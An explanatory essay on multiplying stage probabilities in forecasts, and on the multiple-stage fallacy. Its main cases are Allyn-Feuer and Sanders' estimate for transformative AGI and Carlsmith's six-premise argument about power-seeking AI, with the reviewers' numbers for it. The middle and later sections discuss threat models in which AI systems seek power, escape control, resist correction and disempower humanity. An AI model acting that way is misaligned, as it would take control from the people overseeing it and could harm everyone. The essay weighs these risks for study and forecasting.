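A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large team in a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used stepwise estimates "all the time" and that nobody thought them inaccurate. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* that Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, and Dan Gardner consider splitting questions a key to these forecasters' success. This is good evidence that skilled forecasters can split questions into steps without ruining their forecasts. It doesn't show how well the method works for other people, or how often the top forecasters multiplied a long chain of probabilities.

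Experiments on decomposition have mostly tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Decomposition improved estimates for five of six very large quantities. Direct estimates of the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were typically off by a factor of 93, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 1.9. For smaller quantities, decomposition made three of four estimates worse, and the typical error for yearly immigration from Argentina grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong warned that errors in the same direction compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Errors also compound when a forecaster gives middling probabilities to likely stages, because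 each probability is too low.

Other studies did test probabilities, but combined them differently. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. The usual formula for this is P(A) = P(B) · P(A|B) + P(not B) · P(A|not B). The answers built from parts were more accurate and more consistent, partly because the formula takes a weighted average, which pulls extreme judgments towards the middle. That advantage may not carry over to a stepwise estimate, where multiplying many probabilities moves the result towards zero.

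Gomez and colleagues had 96 people predict three decisions, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants also estimated how likely the decision-maker was to succeed, and how likely success would have to be before the decision-maker would act. Three of the four formulas for combining these estimates produced forecasts that were more accurate than the direct ones. Still, about half of the combined forecasts were less accurate than a flat 50%. None of the formulas multiplied the probabilities of successive stages.

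Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave an AI forecaster three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecaster read the answers to the subquestions and then chose a probability for the whole question, so the test provides little evidence about multiplying probabilities. Answering the subquestions also involved additional research, which could account for the gain.

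*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum review, looked for tests of the disputed method, which multiplies probabilities to forecast a yes-or-no event. It found hardly any evidence either way and proposed an experiment that four forecasters could finish in under six hours. The pseudonymous AronT claims in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that the method gives systematically low answers. That may be right, but the experiments don't establish it, and they don't support the opposite view that careful splitting makes a forecast reliable.

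### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied the method to AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, their figure for the cost of human labor. They listed the steps required and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

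| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots, produced at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
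| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low, and defended themselves in advance against two of the errors Yudkowsky describes. They kept the steps general to leave room for different technical paths. They also imagined a world on its way to transformative AGI, in which companies build chip plants much faster than today but the risks of war and regulation are higher. The third error is harder to rule out. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%.

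Critics in the discussion that followed questioned whether all ten were requirements, since a war might slow AI down without preventing AGI by 2043. Sanders agreed, and the multiplication is still valid if "derailment" means a delay past the deadline. The effect of a war then depends on how much time is left. A five-year delay would make AGI miss the deadline if it was otherwise due in 2041, but not if it was due in 2032. Sanders said something similar about the second step, which would be no obstacle if the algorithms already existed and becomes a greater one the later they arrive. The date of the algorithms is therefore an unstated factor in several of the ten figures. If a single figure for each step averages over early and late dates, the product is too low for the same reason as in the six-step example.

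Events up to late 2026 bear most directly on the first three steps. AI now speeds up programming at the companies that develop it, roughly twofold on some forecasters' estimates, and plays a growing part in AI research. That makes the 60% estimate for the algorithms look low. It also makes the second and third steps more likely, since having the algorithms sooner leaves more time for training and better software lowers running costs. Raising the three figures to 95%, 80% and 50%, and leaving the other seven unchanged, would bring the overall probability to 4%, which is ten times the original and above the 3% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already thought unlikely.

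Faster programming helps less with robots, chip plants and power stations, which still have to be built. New AI laws affect the regulation step, but a law counts as a derailment only if it delays AGI past 2043. The war, pandemic and depression steps cover two decades, so a few years can't settle them. If the risk of a derailing war is spread evenly over 20 years, three and a half years without one raise the 70% chance of avoiding it only to about 75%.

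Even if the 0.4% estimate is correct, it is not an upper bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because most of Sotala's routes to catastrophe require neither cheap robots nor running costs below $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected AI to become far more powerful over the same period, and Sanders called AI safety an important and neglected problem.

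## Carlsmith's six premises and the dispute over survival

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stopped at the arrival of transformative AGI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith first circulated in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, carries a stepwise estimate all the way to catastrophe. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. His worry is that such a system will seek power because power helps with almost any aim. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, with 2070 as the deadline:

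1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
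6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also called the number unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Small increases are enough to do that. For example, if the first five premises rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and the sixth stays the same, the product is 10.4%.

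Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was unsure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He also expected tests to expose many problems before deployment. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of disempowering everyone, and that failures on that scale might provoke a strong enough response to prevent worse ones.

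### The reviewers' numbers

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI), with a median of about 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with Carlsmith's and with those of five reviewers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

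| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
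| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agree about when APS systems will be feasible, and they give the same probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But when each reviewer's six probabilities are multiplied together, the totals differ by a factor of about two million. Premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of about 140,000. Timing matters more among less extreme reviewers. Lifland's total is 58 times Aschenbrenner's, with premise 5 contributing a factor of 4 and premise 1, which concerns timing, a factor of 2.6.

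Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. Reviewers were free to give a total that differed from the product. Kokotajlo went higher because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought pessimists' opinions deserved at least a little deference. The second reason is evidence from outside the six premises, so it can raise the total without showing that any of the six numbers is wrong.

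The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. The last three multiply to 0.5% on theirs and 25% on his. Part of that gap is ethical, since they gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95%, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on what he regarded as largely a philosophical question. But using his figure for that premise would raise their product for all six only from 0.2% to 0.5%. When asked directly about the whole argument, they gave 1%, about five times their product. The two figures can differ without any error in reasoning, because the medians of six separate questions need not multiply to the median answer for all six together.

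Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' arguments had not persuaded him much, though their estimates had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He was unsure how far their records on short-term questions carried over to questions about 2070.

### One in 2ⁿ

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that Carlsmith's estimate was low because of the form of his argument. If each of *n* steps gets a middling guess of about 50%, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

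The reviewers' answers count against the strongest reading of this claim. The reviewers used the same six premises but reached totals that differ by a factor of millions, so the form doesn't dictate the answer, though it may still pull moderately uncertain people towards a similar number. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. He and Carlsmith may have independently weighed the evidence alike, or the form may have pulled both towards middling probabilities for the premises.

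Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with an appendix that compresses the argument into three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is still about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. When he quickly filled in all six premises, he got 69%. He took the eight-point drop as a sign that he too was underestimating the later conditional probabilities, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

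The appendix also turns the argument round, giving probabilities that each bad thing *won't* happen. Soares replied that this leaves the structure as it was. If catastrophe requires all six premises, then humanity is safe if any one of them fails, and six guesses of 50% give a 63 in 64 chance of safety. The test he wanted was a conjunctive account of survival. As an example, he supposed that humanity needs all of the following to reach 2070:

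- at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- a fairly easy technical problem of alignment (75%);
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently (60%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own. He feared that Carlsmith's result depended on which side "gets the conjunctions".

Carlsmith answered that arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation should reflect. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. If one factor, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, drives several steps, that factor should be a premise itself. Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum for the AI argument, because the arrival of the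 technology, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope are separate matters.

He also denied that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% chance that all three conditions hold is the probability of survival only if every failure is fatal. If survival is certain when all three hold and has a 30% chance when any of them fails, its probability is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%.

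Carlsmith accepted that the same check applies to his argument. His six premises are enough for a catastrophe but not all necessary, so 5% is a lower bound. For example, an AI might escape and end up in use even if it didn't look attractive to deploy, or people might mishandle an easy alignment problem. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up exactly half, his total would double to 10%. Missing routes therefore explain little of the gap between 5% and 77%, and the rest has to come from the premises.

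Carlsmith himself attributed the difference to the combined effect of giving more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities on many questions. One was whether there would be useful warnings. Soares expected AI to pass quickly through the range in which it can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't kill everyone. If a warning did come, he expected governments to waste it, as he thought they had wasted the warning of COVID-19. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but cited the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He said he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to go further.

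### Describing success instead of failure

Lifland had a related complaint, that Carlsmith's premises led readers to imagine one dangerous system and forget how many developers must avoid building one. If 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64%. He wanted forecasters to look for "win conditions", a term players of strategy board games use for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, this would be a stable state in which nobody is likely to deploy an AI that disempowers humanity.

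Carlsmith agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is important. But he thought the broad sense of win conditions brought in too much, including misuse of obedient AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even a forecaster concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them. He is right, and the question also arises outside his framing, because a forecaster who takes premise 4 literally, asking whether *some* deployed system will do great damage, already has to count the developers.

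Soares gave a fuller argument in a 2022 post, which put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%. He argued that survival is conjunctive, and ruin therefore disjunctive, because many things have to go right in the wider world, in technical research and inside the organisations that build AI. For instance, a careful developer needs a lead of several years or equally careful rivals, researchers must notice every lethal problem in time to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones.

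Soares anticipated that readers would accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He admitted that the items on his list are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the others, and that success at some items can make up for failure at others. Competence therefore works like the hidden factor in the earlier six-step example, and the chance of survival is higher than the product of the items' separate probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 95% chance of success at each of ten items, the chance of survival is at least about 6%, and an eleventh item barely lowers it.

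So Soares's figure depends less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of human competence, for which he again cited the response to COVID-19. It also depends on the assumption that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. A commenter complained that the list omitted this assumption, which a sceptic can dispute even after accepting every hurdle listed.

### What the reviewers' answers have in common

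AronT, who wrote the 2023 post on the fallacy, looked for correlations in the reviewers' answers. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others, for example to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. AronT suggested that this came from shared rules of thumb. Someone who expects sudden jumps in capability, for instance, will expect alignment to fail suddenly and takeover to be quick. AronT emphasised that the statistics are weak, because only eleven reviewers gave usable answers and the correlations are not independent of one another.

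Even a strong correlation would not show that any single reviewer had failed to condition properly, since optimists and pessimists can each be consistent. But it does make it misleading to combine their views premise by premise. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and Soares's quick attempt makes ten sets. Averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives about 8%. But someone who thinks each of the ten equally likely to be right should multiply each reviewer's numbers first and then average the products, which gives 17%. The second figure is higher because, if the early premises are true, that is evidence for the reviewers who expected them, and those reviewers also tend to give higher probabilities to the later premises.

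Carlsmith made a similar point in his replies to Soares. He thought that the difficulty of alignment and the date of AGI have little to do with each other in reality, but that a hypothesis such as "Eliezer is right about stuff" can link a forecaster's beliefs about them.

### More recent estimates

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the disjunctive account of survival in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The review lists five ways humanity could escape, with each probability conditional on the earlier ones failing: nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%), ordinary training makes them safe (70%), better alignment methods make them safe (70%), a near miss leads people to shut them down (60%), or the AIs cannot defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

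Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy on the grounds that the figures were explicitly conditional. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that someone can call a probability conditional without imagining that the condition holds. He objected in particular to taking an "outside view" of every step. By that method, someone could commit the fallacy in reverse, giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and arriving at a 63% chance of extinction.

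The conditional figures do look generous. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and the better methods are less likely to work too. Lowering the chance that those methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, would triple the total to 7.8%. Harms also named routes that the five stages omit or underweight, including a single rogue among many well-behaved AIs and the gradual loss of human control. He also mentioned misuse, but Bentham's Bulldog had estimated that risk separately, at 8%.

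Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, likewise start from the ways humanity could survive: science hits a barrier, governments ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that leave people alive, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A published reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), says this reverses the usual burden of proof, so that a decision-maker assumes destruction and looks for reasons to expect rescue. The arithmetic is still conjunctive, because destruction requires all four safeguards to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%, which is Soares's 1 in 2ⁿ with n = 4.

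Cappelen and colleagues calculate that the probability of destruction is 66% if each of their four safeguards has a 10% chance of working, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They consider the optimistic end unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a barrier or a ban will stop powerful AI must still be 75% confident that at least one of the other two safeguards will work to keep the risk down to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

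Other models mix the gates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ the probability that it takes over. The other two terms cover failures of alignment and of corrigibility (openness to human correction), and either failure is enough for doom. If someone doesn't know any of the answers and assigns 50% to all four, the result is 18.75%, three times what the same guesses give when every safeguard has to fail. The difference comes entirely from how the author's diagram combines the probabilities.

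*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to multiplying everything in one chain. Instead, it adds the probability of an existential outcome that comes with a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe to the probability of one that comes without it, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. The two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. This would fix one of the omissions Harms complained of, though someone still has to estimate the second probability.

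### What late 2026 changes

Events have made Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2 much more likely than he thought in 2021. AI agents now plan and finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and developers compete to sell systems that act with less supervision. If both premises were certain and his other four probabilities stayed the same, his original 5% estimate would rise to 9.9%. Premise 3 is less settled. It concerns how much harder it is to build safe systems than dangerous ones that look safe, and the flaws in today's alignment and monitoring methods don't resolve that question.

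The later probabilities shouldn't rise merely because the earlier premises have come true, since they were already conditional on those premises. The arrival date of APS systems is a better reason to revise them, because Carlsmith's figures allowed for arrival at any time up to 2070. An early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment beforehand and more time before 2070 for something to go wrong. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. But if capabilities grow gradually, people can learn from smaller failures, which was one of Carlsmith's main reasons for hope about premise 5.

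The risk estimate also depends on whom one believes. If premises 1 and 2 are true, the ten reviewers' figures for the remaining four give an average risk of 26%. This rises to 38% if the reviewers who had thought the two premises likely are given extra weight. That increase is large, but it comes mostly from Soares and Kokotajlo, and ten invited reviewers are not a representative sample of informed opinion. The superforecasters had already given the two premises 80% and 90%. For them, learning that both were true would raise a 1% risk only to about 1.4%, because nearly all of their doubt was about whether AI would do great damage and whether people would fail to stop it.
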